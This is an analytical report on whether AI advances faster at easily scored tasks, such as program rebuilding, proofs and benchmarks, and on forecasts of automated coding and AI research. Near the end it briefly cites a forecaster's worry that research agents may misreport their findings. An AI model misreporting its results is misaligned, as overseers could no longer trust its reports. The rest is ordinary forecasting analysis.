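The agent gets documentation, example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but can't read. It can run the original on unusual inputs to find out how it handles them. Epoch AI also gives the agent a tool that it can use any number of times to score its code against the visible tests. To succeed, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the hidden ones, which make up 34% of the tests on average.

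Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. None of the three solved any of the largest tasks.

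In METR's post on the benchmark, Rein (2026) takes the early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. That is hard to reconcile with METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, also rebuilt gotree. Epoch AI's estimate of how long that job would take an engineer is 80 to 680 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, or roughly 7 to 57 times that horizon. One success doesn't establish a 50% success rate, and no engineer did the job to test the estimate, but even its low end is well above the horizon.

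METR has suggested two reasons. MirrorCode provides a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks. The first reason is about the structure of the task and the second is about effort, and METR said that both might apply. They are also connected, because the original program supplies all the answers, which makes rebuilding it attractive as a training task.

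Models did much worse on a similar benchmark. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also asked agents to recreate programs, giving them only the program and its documentation. None of the nine models fully solved any task, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. By contrast, The Decoder reports that models on MirrorCode typically pass at least 90% of the tests even on tasks they fail.

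The contrast fits the idea that visible tests and a scoring tool help a great deal, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The two benchmarks use different target programs and may have tested different models. They may also have allowed very different amounts of work. Epoch AI says many coding benchmarks stop an attempt after $1 to $10 of computing, while one MirrorCode run cost $2,600. The agents in ProgramBench could also have written their own tests by running the original program, so their task was still far easier to check than a request for new software.

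MirrorCode could help separate METR's two reasons. Researchers could give the same model the same program and budget, once with the visible tests and scoring tool and once without. The difference in results would show how much checking helps during the work. To look for the effect of training, they could compare programming languages. On Epoch AI's leaderboard, models write each program in two languages, usually Go, which is common, and Ada, which is rare. A much lower success rate in Ada on the same specification would suggest that familiarity matters, though some languages are also harder to use.

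Models may also be relying on memory, since most of the target programs are public and models have probably read their code. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised and failed to rebuild others that they did seem to have memorised. These results don't rule out some help from memory.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to other programming. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR employee wrote that MirrorCode had turned out less representative than METR's existing tasks and that models had partly saturated it during development. Yang and colleagues found that agents, unlike human programmers, tended to put everything in one large file. The tests didn't penalise this, but an engineer who later had to change the program might object to it.

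### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

Work in mathematics ranges from very easy to very hard to score. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a computer checks every step. But mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which skip steps that a reader can fill in, so an expert has to check them. A mathematician who invents a new theory may wait decades to learn whether anyone finds it useful.

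AI doesn't seem to be better at formal proofs than at informal ones, though it should be if ease of scoring alone decided what it learns first. Google DeepMind relied on formal proofs to earn a silver-medal score of 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later its Gemini Deep Think won gold with 35 points, and Stanford HAI notes that it worked entirely in ordinary language.

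Later scores seem to show a similar pattern. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a best result of 17% on ArXivLean, a test of formal proofs, in April 2026. Around the same time, The Aggregate Digest gave the model Kimi K2.6 51% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, where people write informal proofs. The two tests use different problems, which may not be equally hard, so the size of the difference means little.

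A likely reason is that people have written far more informal than formal mathematics, so models learn more of it in pretraining. Formal proofs also require details that human readers don't need. A perfect checker apparently doesn't make up for these disadvantages, at least not right away.

But models learn informal mathematics partly with a verifier, since a program can check the final answers to many problems. FrontierMath consists of such problems, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Models may therefore write good informal proofs because what they learn from checkable answers transfers to reasoning that a program can't check.

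AI has also begun to solve open research problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in July 2026, gives examples. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic said that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. The second result is unusually easy to check because anyone with the counterexample can do the calculation.

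Several of the mathematicians thought AI would be worse at "theory-building", meaning inventing new definitions and frameworks. This contrast is useful because it comes from within one field. The same models, trained on the same mathematical literature, are better at the part that is easier to score. But effort still differs, since AI companies give their models open problems and announce the solutions, and there is no obvious equivalent for theories.

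Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, doubts that theory-building will remain beyond AI. He recalls people saying that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence doesn't show whether AI will reach a ceiling on new ideas or get past it with further training.

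In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that, according to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians could make a good test of the collection by checking a random sample of those results. A low error rate would suggest that the model reasons well without a proof checker, while a high one would suggest that it depends on the checker to catch its mistakes. The test would be imperfect because OpenAI may have formalised the easier results first.

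Lean can check a proof, but it can't test whether the theorem was worth proving or whether anyone will understand the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said in July that we are very close to a major result that a computer has verified and nobody can explain. *Understanding AI* retells an older story from William Thurston, who early in his career proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. He explained the ideas behind them less well, and other mathematicians left the subject. His proofs would have passed any checker, but by his own account people had wanted understanding as well as answers.

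### Six fields with a score for every task

If AI progresses faster in some fields mainly because their tasks are easier to score, its progress should be more even across fields when every task has a score. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) comes close to testing this. It has 134 tasks in six fields, with an average of 57 hours of recorded expert effort per task. An agent works for at least 12 hours and can test its work with any tools it has. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which uses hidden tests or private criteria and returns a score or comments.

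The table below gives the average scores after 12 hours for the strongest and weakest of five models, out of 100.

| Field | Tasks | What usually provides the score | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 36 | Tests and speed measurements | 67.4 | 43.0 | 24.4 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Proof checker | 55.0 | 14.1 | 40.9 |
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Checks against hidden data | 48.5 | 30.0 | 18.5 |
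| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Rubrics | 47.0 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| Games | 8 | Score in the game | 39.3 | 16.9 | 22.4 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | Results on hidden cases | 36.5 | 21.5 | 15.0 |

Software is still first, but the rest of the order doesn't follow ease of scoring. Combinatorial optimisation, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, has exact numerical scores, yet it comes last for Opus 4.8, below office work graded with rubrics. However, scores in different fields aren't directly comparable. Many of the optimisation problems have no known best solution, so 36.5 might be closer to the limit of what is possible there than 47.0 is in law or finance.

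Comparing models within a field avoids that problem, because the models face the same tasks and the same judge. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 43.5 in knowledge work, close to GPT-5.5's 45.7. In formal mathematics it scored 24.6, about half of GPT-5.5's 50.0. Ease of scoring can't explain the gap in mathematics, so something about how the developers built and trained the models must matter. Effort could be the reason, but so could model size or computing power.

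The models also differ most in formal mathematics, where the checker is perfect, and least in knowledge work, where the grades are roughest. This may be because extra effort produces more where scoring is better, as the structural explanation predicts. Or the rubrics may make the differences look smaller than they are, for instance by giving some marks to every report that looks competent.

In every field, average scores rose with working time along the same kind of S-shaped curve:

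S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. All fields share this formula, but each has its own values for the three numbers, so progress can be much faster in one field than in another. Several other S-shaped formulas fit the overall averages almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points instead of 0.39.

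The agents did use feedback. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 reached an average score of 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. More attempts alone would not have produced that difference. But *EdgeBench* measures learning during a task, after training has finished, so it can't show what the same feedback would do if developers trained a model on it. It also includes only knowledge work for which experts could write criteria, and it leaves out tasks that depend mainly on vision.

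A rubric doesn't guarantee good work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents prepare tax work from a client's records and have to spot issues the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, earned at least 95% of the rubric's marks in only 10.8% of its attempts. That is a strict standard, and Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if models seem to need more of it. Scores over the next few years would be more informative than this first one. If they rise as quickly as the OSWorld scores did, a good rubric may be nearly as useful as a test suite.

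### Predictions and results

The effort explanation's clearest predictions are about changes in spending, and the structural explanation's are about changes in scoring. In most cases so far, spending and scoring both changed, or one of them changed by an unknown amount.

| Situation | Effort explanation predicts | Structural explanation predicts | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers neglect an easy-to-score skill, then work on it | It lags, then catches up | It catches up quickly once they start | Clock reading rose from 13% to 50%, with people at about 90%; nobody outside knows how much effort went into it |
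| Developers work hard on a hard-to-score skill | It keeps pace with programming | Each gain costs more, or grades rise without better quality | Leading chat assistants are nearly level in public votes, with some signs of adaptation to the voting and no comparison with people |
| Agents rebuild programs with or without visible tests | Little difference if training is the same | Much better results with the tests | Better results with tests, but on different programs and perhaps with much larger budgets |
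| Mathematics with or without a proof checker | The form with more data and investment leads | The formal version leads | Informal mathematics seems to be ahead, though much of it has checkable answers |
| Every task in several fields has a score | Remaining differences follow training | Fields become more alike | Large differences remain, on scales that aren't comparable |
| A leading company spends equally on both kinds of skill | The gap closes at a similar cost | The gap remains or costs far more to close | No published result |

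## What do forecasters say about the order and the length of the gap?

Most forecasters who publish dates expect AI to take over coding by the early 2030s. They disagree more about how soon other skills will follow. Some expect AI to acquire research judgement within months of automating coding, while others expect hard-to-score work to lag by several years. Few have published a date for when AI will write excellent prose.

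### When will AI take over coding?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has revised its dates most often. Lifland and Jurkovic published theirs in April 2025, alongside a combined figure from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and Brendan Halstead appear in later updates, including *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The newest is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) for comparison.

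| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median or central date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 80% range from 2026 to 2040 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 80% range from 2026 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| 31 December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – |
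| 31 December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | – |
| 10 February 2026 | METR | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | – |
| 16 August 2026 | Kokotajlo, by one of three methods | Automated Coder | October 2027 | 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031 |
| 16 August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
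| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | "Likely", if nobody deliberately slows development |

The two-decade window ends around 2046, and every central date in the table is at least 13 years earlier. The last row is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has to code, so it implies that AI will master coding by the same date. However, in April 2025, Lifland and the FutureSearch group each gave at least a 10% chance that the superhuman coder would come after 2050.

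The table has 11 rows but far fewer independent opinions. Most rows come from a few colleagues who revise their views using the same METR data. Their forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. A programming error in their first model exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development along the way, which shifted the model's median by about nine months.

The forecasts are also conditional. The April 2025 forecasts assumed no war, catastrophe or government slowdown, and since August the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. If a long pause delayed automated coding past these dates, the forecasters would not necessarily have misjudged its difficulty.

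### Why the dates vary so much

One assumption accounts for much of the spread: whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the horizon is h today and automated coding needs a horizon of H. That takes n = log₂(H/h) doublings. If the first doubling takes D months, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the wait is

T = D · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

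or simply D · n when r is 1.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work on METR's scale, or about 20,000 hours, which is about 16 doublings away. If every doubling takes equally long, that horizon arrives in 73 months, in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it arrives in 37 months, in 2028, and if each takes 10% longer, it arrives in 168 months, in 2039. A small change in how quickly the doubling time shrinks or grows can therefore move the date by about a decade, though these calculations leave out adjustments for cost, speed and AI's own help with research.

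The AI Futures model has the same weakness. METR found that changing the parameter for how the difficulty of each doubling grows could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, which is outside the two-decade window. METR's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33, partly to avoid relying on such assumptions.

Hilton thinks METR's measurements give almost no support for shrinking doubling times, and that giving the pattern more than about 5% weight based on the data alone would be unreasonable. One of the AI Futures forecasters largely agreed with him about the data but expects the pattern for a conceptual reason. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one-day to two-day projects. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI.

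By August, the AI Futures Project preferred a method that avoids time horizons. It uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is u today, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

T = D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or spring 2028. If today's uplift (u) is really only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the date moves to spring 2030. Even a large error about how useful AI is today therefore shifts the date by only about two years, provided the doubling continues. The full model gives an earlier date than this formula, partly because its doublings get faster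 as AI approaches full automation.

The evidence that uplift is doubling so fast is weaker. It comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and the answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing.

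A more basic objection, from a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's update, is that however much AI speeds up a programmer, the speed-up disappears if the programmer leaves and the AI can't work alone. One of the forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work until it can do all of it, so the speed-up is a reasonable sign of how much is left. This assumes that AI will take over the last tasks at about the same rate as the earlier ones. If the last tasks are deciding what to build and whether it is good enough, progress may slow just before the milestone.

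Naam objects to this kind of forecasting altogether. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, and he finds that OpenAI's internal figures grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. He acknowledges that exponential growth would make up even a hundredfold error in about seven doublings. At four months each, that would delay the forecast by a little over two years. The delay could be much longer if the length of real tasks AI can do is also growing more slowly, so his finding about growth matters more than his estimate of the current level.

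### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

The 65% figure covers a lot of variation, though. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's measured benefit to software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, and argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is closer to practical usefulness than benchmark scores are, but it can also grow when a company sells the same abilities to more customers.

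Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of only 40 hours. By March, she guessed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

Some forecasters have also underestimated how much easy scoring helps. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long. On random tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be only a half to a third as long as on METR's.

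Together, these factors imply that AI's horizon on easily checked programming tasks is roughly 40 to 60 times as long as on the companies' ordinary ones, a difference of between five and six doublings. If both horizons double every four months, AI would reach the same horizon on ordinary tasks about two years later. Some of that gap comes from missing context and unclear instructions rather than from difficulty in scoring.

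### Which skills did researchers expect first?

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when AI will reach particular milestones. In its 2016 survey, the median forecast for writing simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, was about 2024. For high-school essays it was 2026, and for a book good enough to make the New York Times best-seller list it was 2049. The forecasts for code and fiction are about 25 years apart, but the coding milestone was much less demanding.

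The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers had a harder programming milestone, building a website that processes payments from scratch. The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by 2028. They gave the same odds for producing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new release, so they didn't expect a long wait between the programming task and the creative one.

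Language models could write short working programs by about 2021 and passable school essays by 2023, both earlier than forecast. Current coding agents can build a payment website and have completed much larger projects. The song forecast is harder to judge, because the result depends on which musician the AI imitates and how carefully the audience listens. The forecast date for a best-seller is more than two decades away, and sales would be a poor measure of literary quality. The forecasts about code are therefore easier to grade, which could make researchers look better informed about programming than about the arts.

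The survey answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2023 the researchers gave 2047 as the date by which AI had an even chance of outperforming people at every task. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. These two similar questions produced dates 69 years apart, so a gap of a few years between milestones shouldn't be given much weight.

### Research judgement after coding

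In the AI Futures forecasts, research judgement is the main thing still missing once coding is automated. According to a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo's median dates in August by the uplift method were October 2027 for the Automated Coder and November 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, 13 months apart. His 90th percentiles were May 2031 and September 2036, so he also considered a much longer gap possible.

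How long this stage lasts depends largely on two assumptions, namely how fast AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general, and how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. AI Futures Project's three forecasters estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times as much. If AI had median taste when coding was automated, it would still have to make up that fourfold difference to match a top researcher.

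In August, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, partly because of preliminary results from P-Zero Research. These suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on the group's verifiable tasks. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to produce publishable answers to the two NeurIPS questions. Both findings could be right, because a test with known answers might ask which of several experiments worked, whereas the NeurIPS agents had to come up with the experiments and decide when to give up on them.

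The gap is even shorter in the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so research judgement would have to follow automated coding within about a year. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work includes law, management and most kinds of writing, so on this forecast nearly every hard-to-score skill has roughly even odds of catching up with programming almost immediately.

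They used several methods to reach the 2027 date. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. But nobody measures research taste directly on a scale like METR's. The forecasters infer it from the overall speed of progress, so if they have misjudged why progress sped up, their estimate of taste will be wrong.

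Others find this too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged Anthropic's even bolder prediction, that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027, unlikely to come true. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels as well as difficult software, so Anthropic's prediction leaves almost no room for a gap between programming and skills that are hard to score.

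Cotra was more cautious in March. She gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. In Planned Obsolescence, she named research judgement and creativity as the remaining obstacles.

She also explained why AI coding might advance quickly on very large projects. Most year-long software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, so an AI able to do 80-hour tasks could hand out the pieces to copies of itself. But dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months of skilled work, and the people doing the pieces benefit from understanding the whole. Deciding how to divide a project is also harder to score than completing one of the pieces, so this approach still depends partly on judgement.

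### Hilton's case for a gap of several years

Hilton argues for a longer gap in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, which he wrote after AI systems won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought "vastly superhuman" AI mathematicians were a serious possibility within four to eight years. He meant an AI that could take a problem a human mathematician could have solved informally in ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a few hours.

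Hilton reasoned that AI has become superhuman with relatively little research effort wherever scoring was easy and automatic, as in board games and video games. To build AI that surpasses human mathematicians, developers would need a way to generate endless new problems of suitable difficulty and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check. He thought both were within reach of the language models of the time.

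Most other work has no such shortcut. Hilton expects some skill to transfer from verifiable tasks, and he expects companies to pay for slow, expensive real-world feedback when an important skill isn't improving fast enough. But they could take several years to build the means to collect it, so he finds a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible.

Hilton supported this with a revenue estimate. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years, and another tenfold rise in the next four would bring AI companies' revenue to about 1% of the world economy by 2033. However, by August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year for several years, according to AI Futures Project. Anthropic is only one company, and a large share of its growth came from software, so this doesn't show that AI is automating work broadly. But revenue no longer supports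 the claim that broad automation must be slow.

One commenter on Hilton's post doubted that formal proofs would be needed. The commenter suggested that AI might get better at checking informal proofs, as human mathematicians have, and that the same kind of checking might then work for other tasks, including software engineering. Hilton replied that he expected easily checked software tasks to keep pace with mathematics and vaguer ones to lag. He thought most work in the economy was of the vaguer kind. Another commenter had heard from mathematicians that their main difficulty is deciding what to prove.

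About a year later, Hilton wrote that if anything he had underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. This supports the first half of his forecast but not the lag, because faster progress in mathematics could mean either a longer gap or faster progress everywhere. Hilton had also set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. The commenter who doubted the need for formal proofs thought the argument depended heavily on this exclusion, though he still found the overall conclusion plausible.

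### Cotra's ten predictions

In August, Cotra scored ten predictions about 2026 that she had made in January. Planned Obsolescence lists five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. The table's last column is a rough classification that wasn't part of her exercise.

| Task | January probability | Status on 13 August | Ease of scoring |
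|---|---|---|---|
| Play a video game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Easy |
| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not yet | Easy |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | Easy |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous | Mixed |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear | Hard |
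| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off | Hard |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Close | Hard |
| Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet | Hard |
| Make a simple visual novel as good as the worst that sell | 80% | Probably done | Hard |
| Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | 20% | Not yet | Hard |

Her probabilities add up to 1.8 expected successes by December on the three easy-to-score tasks, and AI had already completed two by mid-August. They add up to 3 on the six hard-to-score tasks, of which AI had probably completed one. This difference is consistent with easy scoring helping, but a couple of results in the more than four months left could reverse it. The wedding would also be difficult even if everyone agreed on what made a good one, because it involves phone calls, vendors and months of coordination.

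The predictions were hard to score, just as the tasks were. Cotra used two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, to help. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Fable also first counted the four-minute video as done, but the best examples the models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

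Whether the prediction about a mathematics paper came true depends on which part of the task counts. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof checkers had confirmed them. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the research well enough to write the paper themselves. She decided that AI had met the prediction in spirit, since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, but added that AI's writing was still so poor that the full paper might not appear by December. In this one task, AI succeeded first at the part that a computer can check.

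Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Faster progress on these tasks therefore doesn't show that AI is equally far ahead of expectations at work that is hard to specify.

### Will today's weak skills stay weak?

In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), published in his newsletter Philosophical Multicore, Michael Dickens objects to the assumption that AI will keep improving at coding and mathematics but won't learn much else. In 2021, AI couldn't do arithmetic reliably and could write only short pieces of code. Its most impressive abilities today are in fields where it was nearly useless five years ago. He thinks people should extrapolate from this record that AI will soon learn to do things it currently does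 badly.

Dickens gives the example of the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who had learned to phrase requests in ways that got better results from language models. Within a couple of years, models understood ordinary requests well enough that the skill had lost most of its value. He expects the same to happen to projects that assign AI the tasks it is good at now and plan for people to do the rest for years.

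This is a good argument against treating a present weakness as permanent. It is less useful for predicting the order in which AI will gain skills, because Dickens relies most on arithmetic, code and mathematical research, where a program can check much of the work. Quick gains at those skills are only modest evidence that AI will gain judgement just as quickly. Understanding vague requests is a better precedent, since nobody can write a test suite for it. Dickens says he isn't predicting the order, and his view is compatible with hard-to-score skills arriving soon but still after programming.

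### Could automated programmers close the gap?

If AI automates programming, it could work on its own weaknesses. Agents could build training environments, write and test graders, and run thousands of small experiments to find training methods that need fewer grades. All of this involves a lot of code, and these methods would help most with skills that are hard to grade. A commenter on Hilton's post estimated that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress roughly three times as fast.

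Some evidence suggests that this feedback has begun. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. This was the main reason they moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

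Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the information we most need to predict whether the acceleration will last. The speed-up is also much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster progress. Their analysis does not show how much AI contributed.

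METR's estimate uses Anthropic's internal capability index, which resembles an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Since most benchmarks need a reliable score, a rise in such an index mainly shows that AI is improving faster at tasks someone can grade. It doesn't show whether judgement or prose is also improving twice as fast.

Even perfect programmers can speed up research only so much while other steps stay slow. If coding takes a fraction f of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes

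1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. If coding takes half the time and AI does it 30 times as fast, the project goes 1.9 times as fast. Making the coding instantaneous would raise that only to 2. Choosing the experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results would take up nearly all the remaining time.

Experiments also need computing power, and AI programmers don't add any. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave an example in which AI makes researchers 50% more productive but algorithms improve only 15% faster, because researchers compete for the same computers. Jurkovic attributed about half of AI progress to better algorithms, so overall progress would be about 7 or 8% faster. By August 2026, the AI Futures model also included the time it takes to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from an improved method. This delay made very fast progress after automated coding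 less likely in the model.

Better research taste would partly overcome this limit, since good researchers learn more from the same number of experiments. But agents would already need the skill they are supposed to be building. They could practise predicting the results of small experiments, but would get far less practice at choosing whole research programmes.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project mention other possible bottlenecks. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data could delay automated coding somewhat if synthetic data prove unreliable. Halstead worries that agents' honesty and grasp of what is true may improve more slowly than their technical skill. If research needs both, better coding can't make up for agents that misreport their findings.

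Automated AI research could still shorten the gap considerably. Hilton's lag of two to five years assumed no such help. If progress on hard-to-score skills also ran 1.7 times as fast, the same lag would take between 14 months and three years. But agents that improve AI need to check whether a change has worked, and benchmarks are the easiest way to do so. Automated programmers might therefore speed up coding and mathematics first, so that the gap grows before it shrinks.
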